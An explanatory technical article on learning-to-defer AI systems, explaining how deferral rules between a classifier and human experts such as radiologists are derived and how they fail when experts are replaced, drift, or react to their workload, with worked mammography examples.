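# How AI deferral rules fail when the human decision-makers change after deployment

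## How an AI system decides which cases to hand to a person

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning about AI systems that decide some cases themselves and hand the others to a person. The system uses a learned rule to choose which cases to hand over, or defer. Content moderation has worked roughly this way for years. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes online platforms where an algorithm filters the posts that are easy to judge and human moderators screen the rest. A learning-to-defer system learns its rule from records of how particular people judged past cases. If those people later leave, tire or change their habits, the rule can hand over the wrong cases.

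In a hospital that screens women for breast cancer, an AI might read each mammogram first, then either report the result itself or pass the scan to a radiologist, who decides. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Berlin company Vara has obtained European certification for an AI that reports clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist looking at them. Every other exam still goes to at least one radiologist. European programmes normally require two readings of every mammogram, although by Vara's figures about 97% of the images are normal, and the radiologist workforce is shrinking.

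The classifier is the part of such a system that labels a scan, here as "normal" or "suspicious". The expert is whoever decides the deferred cases, regardless of skill, and in many experiments is a simulation. The deferral rule (often called a rejector in papers) takes the scan as input and returns 0 if the classifier's label stands and 1 if the expert decides. Coverage is the share of cases the AI decides itself, so at 100% coverage the radiologist reads no scans.

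### The combined loss and the optimal rule

The AI and the radiologist together can go wrong in two ways. The classifier mislabels a scan that it kept, or the radiologist misjudges a scan that came to her. Write x for the scan, y for the truth about the patient, h(x) for the classifier's label, m for the radiologist's answer and r(x) for the output of the deferral rule. The combined loss is then

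L(h, r) = E{ (1 − r(x)) · 1(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x) · 1(m ≠ y) }

where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, and E averages over patients and over the expert's answers. Since r(x) is either 0 or 1, only one of the two terms counts for any given scan. So L is just the error rate of the whole arrangement.

If one knew all the probabilities, minimising L would be easy. Fix a single scan. If the AI keeps it, the best it can do is give the most probable label, and its chance of error is one minus the probability of that label. If it defers, the chance of error is one minus the expert's chance of being right on a scan like this. Pick whichever is smaller. That gives the optimal deferral rule:

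defer x when P(m = y | x) ≥ the largest P(y = k | x) over all labels k

In words, defer when the expert's chance of being right on this case is at least the AI's.

The AI's own uncertainty is therefore not enough to determine which cases it should hand over. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, paired with a doctor who is even worse at it. The model should keep those cases, however unsure it is. Conversely, a fairly confident AI should still defer if the doctor is better informed. The doctor may know the patient's history, which images can't supply, and can therefore be more accurate on some cases than even the best possible image classifier.

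The rule can also account for the resources used each time the radiologist reads a case. If those resources count as much as c mistakes, the AI should defer only when her chance of being right exceeds its own by at least c.

### Complementarity, in a two-group example

Suppose the scans fall into two equally large groups, A and B, which the system can tell apart. The AI is right on 90% of A and 70% of B. The radiologist is right on 80% of A and 90% of B. The optimal rule keeps A and defers B, so coverage is 50%.

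| Who decides | Right on A | Right on B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Expert alone | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| AI decides A, expert decides B | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Expert decides A, AI decides B | 80% | 70% | 75% |

The split scores 90%, better than the AI or the radiologist alone. This is called complementarity, and it is possible because the two err on different cases. The AI can be the weaker reader overall. In the example it scores five points below the radiologist, yet adding it raises the result five points above hers. However, each must be better than the other on one group of cases. An AI that was better on both groups should keep every case. The last row shows that when the split is reversed, so that each reader gets the group they handle less well, the result is worse than either alone, even at the same coverage.

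The information in the scan also limits how much complementarity a rule can use. If the AI and the radiologist make their mistakes independently within each group, at least one of them is right on 97.5% of the scans. Splitting the scans by group gets 90% right. A rule can't gain the remaining 7.5 percentage points unless something in the scan distinguishes the group A cases where the radiologist is right and the AI is wrong.

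Real screening data show the same pattern. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, a study that Vara funded, tested an AI on exams from two German screening sites that had played no part in its training. On its own, the AI caught 84.6% of the cancers, against 87.2% for a single radiologist, and correctly cleared 91.3% of the healthy women, against 93.4%. They then simulated a split in which the AI decided the exams on which it was confident, in either direction, and the radiologists' recorded decisions settled the others. Compared with the radiologist alone, the split caught 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers and cleared 1.0 point more of the healthy women, while the AI correctly classified 63.0% of all exams as normal. The split did better because the AI, though weaker on average, was more accurate than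 the radiologist on the exams it kept. Every cancer in the data was one that screening had found, so all of these detection rates leave out the cancers that the screening programme missed.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

Deferral rules descend from the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer and which Chow studied from 1957 onwards. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the optimum rule for declining, along with the general relation between the share of cases a system rejects and the share it gets wrong. Each rejection carries the same fixed penalty c, and the classifier should answer only if its estimated probability of being right is at least 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the AI in the two-group example would keep A and reject B. That split is right in the example, but the AI would make the same one in a hospital whose radiologist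 was worse than the AI on B, because the rule doesn't take her record into account.

Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the expert's actual loss on each case, and called the result learning to defer. They proved that the older problem, learning to reject, is the special case in which the expert's loss is the same on every case. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) notes that deleting the expert's term from the learning-to-defer objective leaves learning to reject.

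Their training method was not guaranteed to find the optimal rule. Mozannar and Sontag's implementation of it, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's loss stayed the same, so keeping a case always seemed better than deferring it. Mozannar and Sontag proposed a training loss that provably leads to the optimal rule, at least in principle.

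### Training on the expert's past answers

The probabilities in the optimal rule are unknown, so the system has to estimate them from records. Each record needs the scan, the correct answer (from a biopsy, say) and the radiologist's answer. The records have to include scans of the kind the AI will later keep for itself, since otherwise the system can't tell whether the AI or the radiologist is better at them.

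Such records are expensive to collect, so several researchers have looked for ways to use fewer. Madras and colleagues suggested pooling decisions from many people, arguing that human decision-makers show common trends. Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10H, which holds about fifty crowdworkers' labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, to simulate an average annotator who was right 95.2% of the time. They gave the system the annotator's answers for only 5,000 images. A helper model learned from these answers to predict whether the annotator would be right on the other 50,000 training images, which is the only information about the annotator that training requires. The resulting system decided about 52% of test images itself and handed the rest to the annotator, and together they were right on 96.3% of all test images. A simpler method, which trained a classifier and a model of the annotator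 separately and compared their confidence, reached 95.1%, about the same as the annotator alone.

The aim is to make the combined loss on the records as low as possible, but training cannot minimise that loss directly because it only counts mistakes. A small adjustment to a neural network usually leaves the loss unchanged and occasionally makes it jump, so training has no slope to follow. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in for the real one. They mainly want the surrogate to be consistent, meaning that whatever minimises it also minimises the real loss.

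Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more label. For the mammograms, the network produces three scores, s(normal), s(suspicious) and s(defer). The softmax function turns these into positive shares that add up to one:

p(k) = exp s(k) / ( exp s(normal) + exp s(suspicious) + exp s(defer) )

The loss on one past scan is then

−log p(y) − 1(m = y) · log p(defer)

The label term, −log p(y), is the ordinary loss for training a classifier. It is small when the true label has a large share, so training pushes that label's score up. The deferral term, −log p(defer), does the same for the "defer" score, but the factor in front of it is zero unless the radiologist was right on that scan. If she was wrong, only the label term is left, and because the shares must add up to one, raising the true label's share pushes "defer" down. If she was right, the label term still pushes "defer" down,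 but the deferral term pushes it up.

Mozannar and Sontag show that, over many similar scans, the loss is lowest when each label k has the share P(y = k | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x)) and "defer" has the share P(m = y | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x)). Because the denominators are the same, "defer" has the largest share exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the AI, which is again the optimal rule. For a scan from group B where the AI's best label has probability 0.7 and the radiologist is right with probability 0.9, the shares are 0.37 for the best label, 0.16 for the other label and 0.47 for "defer", so the radiologist gets the scan. For a scan from group A, where those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the shares are 0.50, 0.06 and 0.44, so the AI keeps it.

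Later surrogates include a "one-vs-all" version by Verma and Nalisnick, which *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) describes as also consistent and better at estimating the expert's chance of being right. The consistency guarantee is limited because it covers the best of all possible functions, and a real network can represent only some of them. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that surrogates of this family can lose their guarantee when the choice of models is restricted, even if the remaining models include a perfect solution.

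A limited model cannot be good at everything, so it should presumably be good at the cases it will keep. Mozannar and Sontag tested this in 200 simulated trials with simple linear models and an expert who was as good as possible on one of two groups. Letting the classifier ignore every training case that the expert had got right beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average. But the resulting classifier is weak by design on the kinds of cases the expert handled well in the training data.

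The trained scores also let the hospital choose its coverage. It can rank the scans by how far the "defer" score exceeds the best label's score, and defer from the top of the list until the radiologist's time runs out. Mozannar and Sontag did this with CheXpert, a public collection of some 224,000 chest X-rays. Their simulated expert was always right on patients with support devices visible in the image and right 70% of the time on everyone else. The AI and expert together did best at intermediate coverage, where they did better than either alone. This is good evidence that the method can find complementarity when it exists, but weaker evidence of how much exists between real radiologists and real AIs, because the researchers built it into the simulated expert.

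### Two assumptions in the formula

The decision to hand over a case depends on P(m = y | x), the expert's chance of being right on that case. In the formula, this chance depends only on the case. Madras and colleagues explicitly treat the decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box".

One assumption is that the expert's accuracy on a given case stays fixed, because P(m = y | x) does not depend on the date, the time of day or who the expert is. If a radiologist was right on 90% of group B when the hospital collected its records, she or anyone who replaces her must still be right on 90% of it when the system runs. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) observes that most existing systems make this assumption. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard formulation also assumes the same pool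 of experts throughout deployment. Tailor and colleagues write that the system will misallocate cases if the expert's behaviour changes.

The other assumption is that the expert's accuracy does not depend on the deferral rule. The rule r appears in the combined loss as a switch between the AI and the radiologist, and nowhere inside P(m = y | x). The loss therefore assumes that she reads a given scan equally well whether it is one of fifty that day or one of two hundred, whether most of the others are normal or suspicious, and whether or not she knows that the AI passed it on. The German mammography study relies on this assumption. Its radiologists made their decisions in ordinary practice, on all patients and without AI, and the simulation reused those decisions for the exams that the AI would have referred. Leibig and colleagues say they did this to avoid having to hypothesise about how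 people and AI interact. A retrospective study can hardly do otherwise, but a radiologist working with the real system would see a list from which the AI had already removed most of the normal scans. None of the readings used to calculate the 2.6-point gain in detection were made under those conditions.

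## What makes a deferral rule outdated, and what that costs

For each case x, the optimal rule compares the AI's chance of being right, a(x), with the expert's, e(x) = P(m = y | x). A deferral rule is outdated if it was right for the expert it was trained on but is wrong for the expert as they are now. This can happen because a different person takes over, the same person changes over time, or the rule itself affects how well the person judges.

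### Replacement, drift and reaction

In a replacement, a different person takes over the deferred cases, and a new function e′(x) replaces e(x). The new person may be better than their predecessor on some cases and worse on others. Tailor and colleagues treat the expert's identity as a second input, so the expert's chance of being right becomes P(m = y | x, expert). The optimal rule then also depends on who the expert is. It may defer a scan when one radiologist is on duty but let the AI decide the same scan when her colleague is on duty.

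Drift means the same expert's accuracy changes over time for reasons the deferral rule did not cause. The expert's chance of being right becomes e(x, t), a function of the case x and the time t. For Mou and colleagues, t is a position in a sequence, such as the thirtieth scan of a working day, and the optimal rule repeats its comparison at every t. Accuracy can rise as well as fall. In an experiment by Dang and colleagues on the Reuters4 dataset, an expert who starts out strong on classes 1 and 2 gradually becomes strong on classes 3 and 4 instead. They vary the experts' availability separately, since an expert can return from an absence just as accurate as before.

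Reaction means that the expert's accuracy depends on the deferral rule. The chance of being right becomes e(x, r), where r is the whole rule and not just its output on one scan. The rule can affect the expert through how many cases it sends, which ones it sends, or what information it provides about them. For example, *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert whose accuracy depends on how many cases the AI has already deferred in the session.

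A radiologist's tiredness is drift if it grows with time, however many scans she reads, and reaction if it grows with each scan the AI sends her. Mou and colleagues' simulated experts tire with time, so their accuracy at step 30 is the same whether the AI kept the first 29 cases or deferred them all. In Zhang and colleagues' model, only deferred cases add to the expert's workload. A hospital can keep up with drift by updating the rule, but if the radiologist is reacting to the scans she is sent, each update changes her accuracy again.

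The line between replacement and drift is less sharp. Tailor and colleagues' examples of experts the system has not seen before include a radiologist from the training data whose judgment has since declined through illness. By the definitions above that is drift, though the system could not distinguish a sudden enough decline from the arrival of a new person. The practical difference is that under gradual drift, a radiologist's answers from last week still help a good deal in predicting her performance today, but they may help little in predicting her successor's.

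### Changes in the cases and in the AI

A rule can also go wrong while the expert stays the same, if the data change after the model is trained. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza (2026) objects that most definitions are based only on the joint distribution of inputs and labels and don't distinguish which part of the process behind the data has changed. He proposes sorting drift by its cause.

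Four parts of a deferral system can change: how often each kind of case arrives, P(x); the correct answers for those cases, P(y | x); the expert's answers, P(m | x, y); and the classifier. Replacement, drift and reaction are all changes in the expert's answers.

A change in how often each kind of case arrives does no harm by itself, because the optimal rule decides case by case. In the two-group example, the AI is right on 90% of group A and 70% of group B, and the radiologist on 80% and 90%. If group A grows from half of the scans to four-fifths, the AI should still keep A and defer B. Coverage rises to 80%, and accuracy stays at 90%. (The new mix may affect how the radiologist judges, but that is a change in her answers.)

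A change in the correct answers is easier to mistake for a change in the expert. Suppose a new kind of tumour appears that looks like harmless tissue. The radiologist gives the same answers to the same images as before, but more of them are wrong, so e(x) falls. Mou and colleagues avoid this confusion by holding the task fixed and letting only the expert's answers change.

A new version of the classifier changes a(x). If an update raised the AI's accuracy on group B from 70% to 92%, the AI should keep B as well. The hospital knows when it installs an update and can run the new version on its old scans first, but it may get no notice when a radiologist's accuracy changes.

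Even when the hospital notices that a radiologist has become less accurate, it may not know whether the AI is responsible. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) uses the term "performative drift" for changes that a deployed model's own predictions cause. The paper points out that ordinary drift detectors can't distinguish these from changes that would have happened anyway, and proposes a detector that can. The hospital could also run an experiment in which it varies the share of scans the AI defers, in randomly chosen weeks, and sees whether the radiologist's accuracy changes with it.

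### The cost of misrouting

How much does an outdated rule cost? Under a rule r, the share of cases the system gets right is

accuracy(r) = average of { a(x) + r(x) · [e(x) − a(x)] }

where the average runs over all cases. The AI's accuracy counts for every case, and each deferral swaps it for the expert's. The best rule, r*, defers exactly where the bracket is positive. Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives

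accuracy(r*) − accuracy(r) = average of { |e(x) − a(x)| · 1(r(x) ≠ r*(x)) }

Cases on which the two rules agree add no loss. On the others, the outdated rule uses the weaker reader, and the loss is the gap between the two readers. The overall loss from misrouting is therefore the share of cases that go to the wrong reader, multiplied by the average gap on those cases. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derived this result for cascades, in which a small AI model passes some cases to a larger one. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* extends it to losses other than simple error counts.

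In the two-group example, a new radiologist takes over. She is right on 95% of group A cases and 60% of group B cases. The outdated rule still has the AI decide group A cases and defers group B cases to her.

| Radiologist and split | Right on A | Right on B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist, AI keeps A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| New radiologist, AI keeps A (outdated rule) | 90% | 60% | 75% |
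| New radiologist, AI keeps B (correct rule) | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| New radiologist alone | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| AI alone | 90% | 70% | 80% |

The system falls from 90% to 75%, which is worse than either the AI or the new radiologist alone. Of the 15 points lost, 7.5 are unavoidable, since no way of dividing the two groups between this AI and this radiologist can achieve more than 82.5%. Misrouting causes the other 7.5. The formula gives the same figure, because the rule loses 5 points on A and 10 points on B, and each group is half of the scans.

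A change in the expert makes the rule outdated only when the expert's accuracy crosses the AI's, because only then does the rule send cases to the less accurate of the two. Suppose the first radiologist stays, but her accuracy on group B falls from 90% to 75%. The system's accuracy drops to 82.5%, which is a loss to patients. But the AI is right on only 70% of B, so the radiologist should still get those scans, and retraining the rule would gain nothing. In an experiment on abusive tweets, Mou and colleagues ensured that crossings would occur by inventing accuracy curves that each cross the classifier's accuracy at least once.

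A rule can also become outdated when an expert improves. If the first radiologist's accuracy on group A rises from 80% to 95% while her accuracy on group B stays at 90%, she should read every case, and overall accuracy would be 92.5%. Under the old rule, the AI still decides group A, so overall accuracy stays at 90% and the hospital loses 2.5 points without seeing any decline. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect an outdated rule, since it fell by 7.5 points when the rule was still right and didn't change when the rule had become wrong.

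The correction a rule needs also depends on whether the expert's accuracy changes by the same amount on every case. If she loses 25 points everywhere, her lead over the AI shrinks by 25 points everywhere, so deferral still helps most on the same cases. The hospital can correct the rule by raising the lead it requires before deferring. That doesn't work for the replacement above. The first radiologist was 10 points behind the AI on A and 20 ahead on B, whereas the new one is 5 ahead on A and 10 behind on B. A system that still ranks B above A can defer nothing, only B, or both. Its best option is to defer nothing, which scores 80%. To reach 82.5%, it has to learn to rank A above B and defer only A.

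How much an outdated rule hurts performance depends on how far and how often the two accuracies cross. In Mou and colleagues' image-labelling experiment, simulated experts were given the accuracy curves of three real annotators. A rule that ignored time scored between 0.9 and 3.5 points lower than rules that accounted for it. That is much less than the 7.5 points in the two-group example, where every scan goes to the wrong reader.

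### Why reaction makes deferral a planning problem

The misrouting formula holds e(x) fixed when comparing two rules. This is valid for replacement or drift, where the expert would be equally accurate under either rule, but not for reaction, where the expert's accuracy depends on the rule.

Suppose some of the hospital's scans are hard, and the AI can't tell one hard scan from another. The AI is right on 80% of them. The radiologist would be right on 95% if she saw hardly any, but her accuracy falls by 3 points for every 10% of the hard scans that the AI defers to her. If the AI defers a share s of the hard scans, she is right on 95 − 30s percent of those she receives.

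| Share of hard scans deferred | Radiologist's accuracy | Accuracy on all hard scans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% |
| A quarter | 87.5% | 81.9% |
| Half | 80% | 80% |
| All | 65% | 65% |

A system that compares current accuracies starts by deferring everything to the radiologist, because her accuracy is 95% and the AI's is 80%. Her accuracy then drops to 65%, so the system takes all the hard scans back. She recovers, and at the next comparison she looks better than the AI again. If the system spends equal time in each state, it averages 72.5%, compared with 80% for the AI alone.

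Smaller adjustments would stop the swinging. If the system shifts a few scans at a time towards whichever reader is currently more accurate, it settles at deferring half of the hard scans. At that point the radiologist and the AI are both right 80% of the time, so the hospital pays her to read those scans without gaining any accuracy.

The accuracy on all hard scans, in percent, is

80 · (1 − s) + (95 − 30s) · s = 80 + 15s − 30s²

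which is highest at s = 1/4, where it reaches 81.9%. At that point the radiologist is still 7.5 points better than the AI, so it seems wasteful not to send her more. But each extra scan slightly lowers her accuracy on all the scans she already has. At a quarter, this loss exactly cancels the gain on the extra scan.

The misrouting formula gives the wrong answer at both points if it uses her current accuracy. When half of the hard scans are deferred, the gap is zero, so the formula shows no misrouting, although a better split exists. When a quarter are deferred, the gap is 7.5 points on the three-quarters that the AI keeps, so the formula gives a loss of 5.6 points, although no split can do better. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes stable from optimal predictive models in general: a stable model is the best choice for the data its own deployment produces,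 while an optimal model does best once its effect on the data is also counted. Here, deferring half is stable and deferring a quarter is optimal.

Economists know the same problem from road traffic. *Resource Augmentation* (2020) gives the classic example, in which two roads connect the same two places. One always takes an hour, and the other takes a fraction of an hour equal to the fraction of drivers using it. Every driver picks the second road because it is never slower, so they all take an hour. If half took each road, the average would be 45 minutes. Each driver ignores the delay they cause others, just as a system that compares current accuracies doesn't account for how one more scan affects the radiologist's other readings.

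The standard correction is a toll equal to the harm that one more driver does to everyone else on the road. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) calculates it by multiplying the best level of traffic by the rate at which delay grows with traffic. For the radiologist, that is a quarter times 30, or 7.5 points. If the system requires her to be at least 7.5 points better than the AI, small adjustments will settle at a quarter instead of a half. This margin doesn't prevent the swinging, because a system that moves all the hard scans at once would still send them all to her as soon as her accuracy returned to 95%.

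To set the toll, the hospital has to know how much the radiologist's accuracy changes with her workload, and its old records may not show this. If they date from before the AI arrived, when she read every hard scan, they give her accuracy only at that full load, where it was 65%. A rule trained on them would never defer a hard scan, even though she could reach 87.5% with a quarter of the load.

In practice, cases arrive one after another, and each deferral affects later ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat deferral as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard framework for choosing a series of actions when each action changes the situation for the next. The constraints limit the share of cases deferred. The system bases each choice on the current case and the expert's workload so far, which rises by one with each deferral, and aims to get the most decisions right over the whole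 session. It may therefore keep a case that the expert would handle slightly better, so that she is fresher for one on which the AI is much worse than she is.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the optimal rule for a related problem, in which the experts are always right but deferred cases have to wait for them. The system should defer when the expected cost of an AI error exceeds the marginal cost of deferral, which is the cost of the review plus the expected increase in later costs from a longer queue. The paper also proves that the total extra cost of an imperfect policy is the expected sum of the gaps between these two costs over its wrong decisions. This has the same form as the misrouting formula, except that each gap now includes the effect on later cases.

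The effects can last well beyond a single session. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) proposes judging any division of work by its present performance plus the discounted value of the skills and habits it produces, minus the cost of switching to it. By that standard, a hospital might reasonably give a junior radiologist some scans that the AI reads better today, if the practice would make her good enough later.

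Comparing current performance can go badly wrong over such periods. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of a person whose skill grows with practice and decays with delegation. If the person always delegates the same share of the work, skill settles at the same level wherever it started. If delegation rises whenever the AI is doing better, the person ends up either highly skilled and delegating nothing or low-skilled and delegating everything, and a small difference at the start can decide which. Results may improve at first and still end up worse than if the person had never used AI, and a more capable AI makes the low-skill outcome possible from more starting points. The model is meant to illustrate the general pattern and is not fitted to real people. In it, the person chooses when to delegate, but a deferral rule that repeatedly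 compares current accuracies could set off the same process in an expert who needs practice to stay good.

The loss of skill can also make the AI look more useful than it is. In Heydari's example, a team's score with AI falls from 90 to 85, while the person's score without it falls from 80 to 70. The AI's apparent benefit grows from 10 points to 15, although the team is doing worse.

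## When a different expert takes over

In the two-group example, a change of radiologist cut the system's accuracy from 90% to 75%, and a rule fitted to the new radiologist would have recovered half of the loss. But fitting a rule normally takes thousands of her answers, and on her first morning the hospital has none. Tailor and colleagues point out that when one doctor goes off duty and another takes over, the hospital has to bring a new deferral system online, and that it has to train another for everyone who joins the staff. A radiologist from a neighbouring hospital who is covering a staff shortage might leave before her system was ready.

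One simple remedy is to train a single rule for the average expert. The system weights the deferral term in the training loss by the share of experts who were right, rather than counting it only when one particular expert was right. The resulting rule works if the experts are all much alike. Tailor and colleagues show how it fails when they differ, using artificial data in three clusters. In one cluster the two labels are mixed evenly, so the classifier can only guess. They simulated three experts, who were right on 1%, 80% and 95% of cases. The average-expert rule deferred the same cases to all of them, which was too many for the worst expert and too few for the best. A rule that adapted to each expert after seeing 60 of their answers deferred nothing to the worst and the whole mixed cluster to the best.

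Another remedy is to ask each new expert for fewer answers. *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (Hemmer, Thede and colleagues, 2023) trains a model on the answers an expert has given and uses it to predict the missing ones. The records then take less work to collect, but the hospital still has to train a deferral system on them for each new expert.

### From a few judged cases to a deferral score

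Tailor and colleagues instead train one system on many experts and give it a context set for whoever is on duty. A context set is a small batch of images, each paired with the correct answer and the new expert's answer. A radiologist could produce one by reading some old scans before her shift. The set should be recent, and as large as possible without taking too much of her time. The experiments used 50 cases for traffic signs and 140 for skin lesions.

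The classifier doesn't need the context set, because the truth about a patient doesn't depend on who is on duty. Only the "defer" score changes with the expert. Tailor and colleagues proved that the surrogate loss is still consistent when that score takes a description of the expert as an extra input. The description could be facts such as years of practice and certifications, but they preferred to learn it from the context set. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model trains on many related tasks, here one for each expert, so that it can learn a new one from a few examples.

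The method, L2D-Pop, has two versions. The fine-tuning version starts from the average-expert system. When a new expert arrives, it trains only the network's final layers on her context set, for 1 to 20 more steps. Too few steps would leave the rule fitted to the average expert, while too many would overfit it to her small context set.

The other version uses a neural process, a network that takes a whole dataset as input. It converts each context case's image, correct answer and expert's answer into a list of 128 numbers, then averages these lists into a single description of the expert. Another small network combines this description with the new image and outputs the "defer" score. The system does not need retraining when the expert changes. A plain average gives every context case the same weight, but an expert who is poor overall may be excellent on cases like the new one. Tailor and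 colleagues therefore also tried an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to context cases that resemble the new one. If the new image shows a car, the expert's earlier answers on cars count for more.

In the timing test on 5,000 images, the neural process took about 15 seconds and fine-tuning took 248 seconds. But the expert changed every eight images. A hospital would only need to fine-tune once per shift, so the difference would matter much less there.

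Without a context set, the fine-tuning version can keep treating the newcomer as average. The neural process behaved differently in a test on CIFAR-10, where the AI handled nearly 99% of the cases itself. Tailor and colleagues call this a safe decision, but it is safe only if the AI is at least as good as the people it would otherwise defer to. In the two-group example, having the AI handle every case scores 80%, while the usual split with the first radiologist scores 90%.

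### Results as experts become more varied

All the experts in these experiments were simulated. Each was always right on a few classes (five of the 43 kinds of traffic sign, or one of the seven kinds of skin lesion). On every other class, the expert was right with probability p and otherwise guessed at random. At p = 0.1 the experts were narrow specialists in different classes, and at p = 0.95 they were almost interchangeable. Tailor and colleagues trained the system on ten experts, then replaced five of them with newcomers and drew one of the new ten at random for each test image.

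Both versions beat the average-expert system by the most when the experts were most specialised, and the neural process gained more than fine-tuning did. The experts also got more of their deferred cases right, so the gain came at least partly from sending them more suitable cases. The advantage shrank as p rose, as expected, since an average describes similar experts well. With a limit on the share of cases the system could defer, the neural process was less reliable, and on traffic signs and skin lesions it kept up with the average-expert system only at p = 0.1.

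Half of the experts in the test had also been in the training data, so the results don't isolate how well the method handles new experts. The simulated specialists were also unusually easy to tell apart, because each was either perfect on a kind of traffic sign or wrong nearly nine times in ten. Fifty context cases spread over 43 kinds of sign provide little more than one answer per kind, which can be informative about specialists like these. So few answers would help very little in distinguishing a doctor who is right 85% of the time from one who is right 75% of the time.

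### What twenty judged cases reveal

Suppose the new radiologist judges 20 old scans and her true accuracy is 85%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one, is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 20) ≈ 0.08

or 8 percentage points. If she gets 17 right, a 95% confidence interval for her true accuracy runs from about 62% to 97%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases, so getting it down to 2 points would take about 320.

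A deferral rule needs the new expert's accuracy on each type of case, not just her overall accuracy. If the 20 scans are split evenly between two groups, the standard error of her accuracy in each group is 11 percentage points. With 20 skin lesions spread over seven classes, there are about three per class, and the standard error is roughly 21 points.

In the two-group example, the new radiologist is right on 95% of group A and 60% of group B, against 90% and 70% for the AI. Suppose the hospital tests her on ten scans from each group and defers a group to her if her score at least equals the AI's known accuracy. She has a 91% chance of scoring nine or more on group A, so the rule will usually send her that group, as it should. But she has a 38% chance of scoring seven or more on group B, in which case the system will wrongly keep sending her that group too. Averaged over the possible test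 results, the new rule gets about 80.4% of scans right, compared with 75% under the outdated rule and 82.5% with full knowledge of her skills. This is barely better than letting the AI decide everything, which gets 80% right and needs no test. To reduce the risk of wrongly sending her group B to about 5%, the hospital would need her answers on roughly 70 scans from that group alone.

### Adding prior knowledge about experts

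Statisticians usually handle a small sample by combining it with what is already known. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a method called EA-L2D. The method represents each expert by an estimated accuracy for each class and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, rather than by a learned list of numbers that nobody can interpret.

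The estimate starts from a prior, which expresses what the system expects before seeing any answers. For a percentage, the convenient choice is a Beta distribution with two settings, α and β. These act like imaginary earlier cases, of which the expert got α right and β wrong. If the context set contains n cases from a class and the expert got t of them right, the new estimate is

(α + t) / (α + β + n)

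With α = 8 and β = 2, the estimated accuracy is 80% before an expert has answered anything. If the expert then gets three out of three right, the estimate rises to 85% rather than 100%. If the expert gets two out of three right, it falls to 77% rather than 67%. As n grows, the real answers outweigh the imaginary ones.

The prior helps if the new expert resembles the people it was based on. Suppose the hospital uses the same prior for group B, and a typical radiologist really is right on 80% of it. After ten test scans, the system would wrongly take group B away from such a radiologist 12% of the time without the prior and 3% of the time with it. The radiologist in the example, however, is right on just 60% of group B. For her, the prior raises the chance of wrongly deferring group B from 38% to 63%, so the system is slower to adjust to the expert for whom the old rule does most damage.

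L2D-Pop depends on a similar premise, though less visibly. Tailor and colleagues assume that new experts come from the same population as those in the training data, and argue that radiologists at a hospital share much of their training and certification. The assumption seems reasonable for a colleague at the same hospital, but more doubtful for a trainee or someone who learned on different equipment in another country.

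*Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* tests its method, EA-L2D, on experts who differ from the training population. On microscope images of blood cells, EA-L2D was 83% accurate with such experts, compared with 65% for L2D-Pop. These figures average over every possible deferral rate, from deferring nothing to everything, including rates that no hospital would choose. The researchers also simulated their experts class by class, with about 15 context cases per class, so the experts had the kind of skill that EA-L2D assumes.

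### Removing the names of the classes

Strong and colleagues later revised the paper, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026 as *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*. It offers an explanation of why L2D-Pop struggles with unfamiliar experts. L2D-Pop has fixed inputs for each class, so it can learn a shortcut during training, such as "defer when the expert is strong on class 3". Suppose every doctor in the training data was strongest on either melanomas or moles. The network learns how to respond to strength on those two classes. A new doctor who is strongest on vascular lesions activates inputs that the network has had little chance to learn to use, even though the logic of deferring to a specialist is the same.

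The proposed remedy relies on a symmetry. Renaming the classes in the same way across the AI's output, the correct answers and the expert's answers should not change which patients go to the expert. Strong and colleagues prove that the optimal deferral rule has this property and that L2D-Pop's network in general lacks it. Identity-Free Deferral guarantees the property by withholding the class names from the deferral rule.

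*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* reduces each case and expert to six numbers: the AI's confidence in its own top class and in the class on which the expert seems strongest, the expert's estimated accuracy on each of those two classes, and the uncertainty of each estimate. Suppose the AI gives a lesion a 50% chance of being a melanoma and a 35% chance of being a mole, and the doctor's estimated accuracy is 80% on melanomas and 95% on moles, her best class. The rule receives those four percentages and the two uncertainties. It would make the same decision if the same six numbers described vascular lesions and warts.

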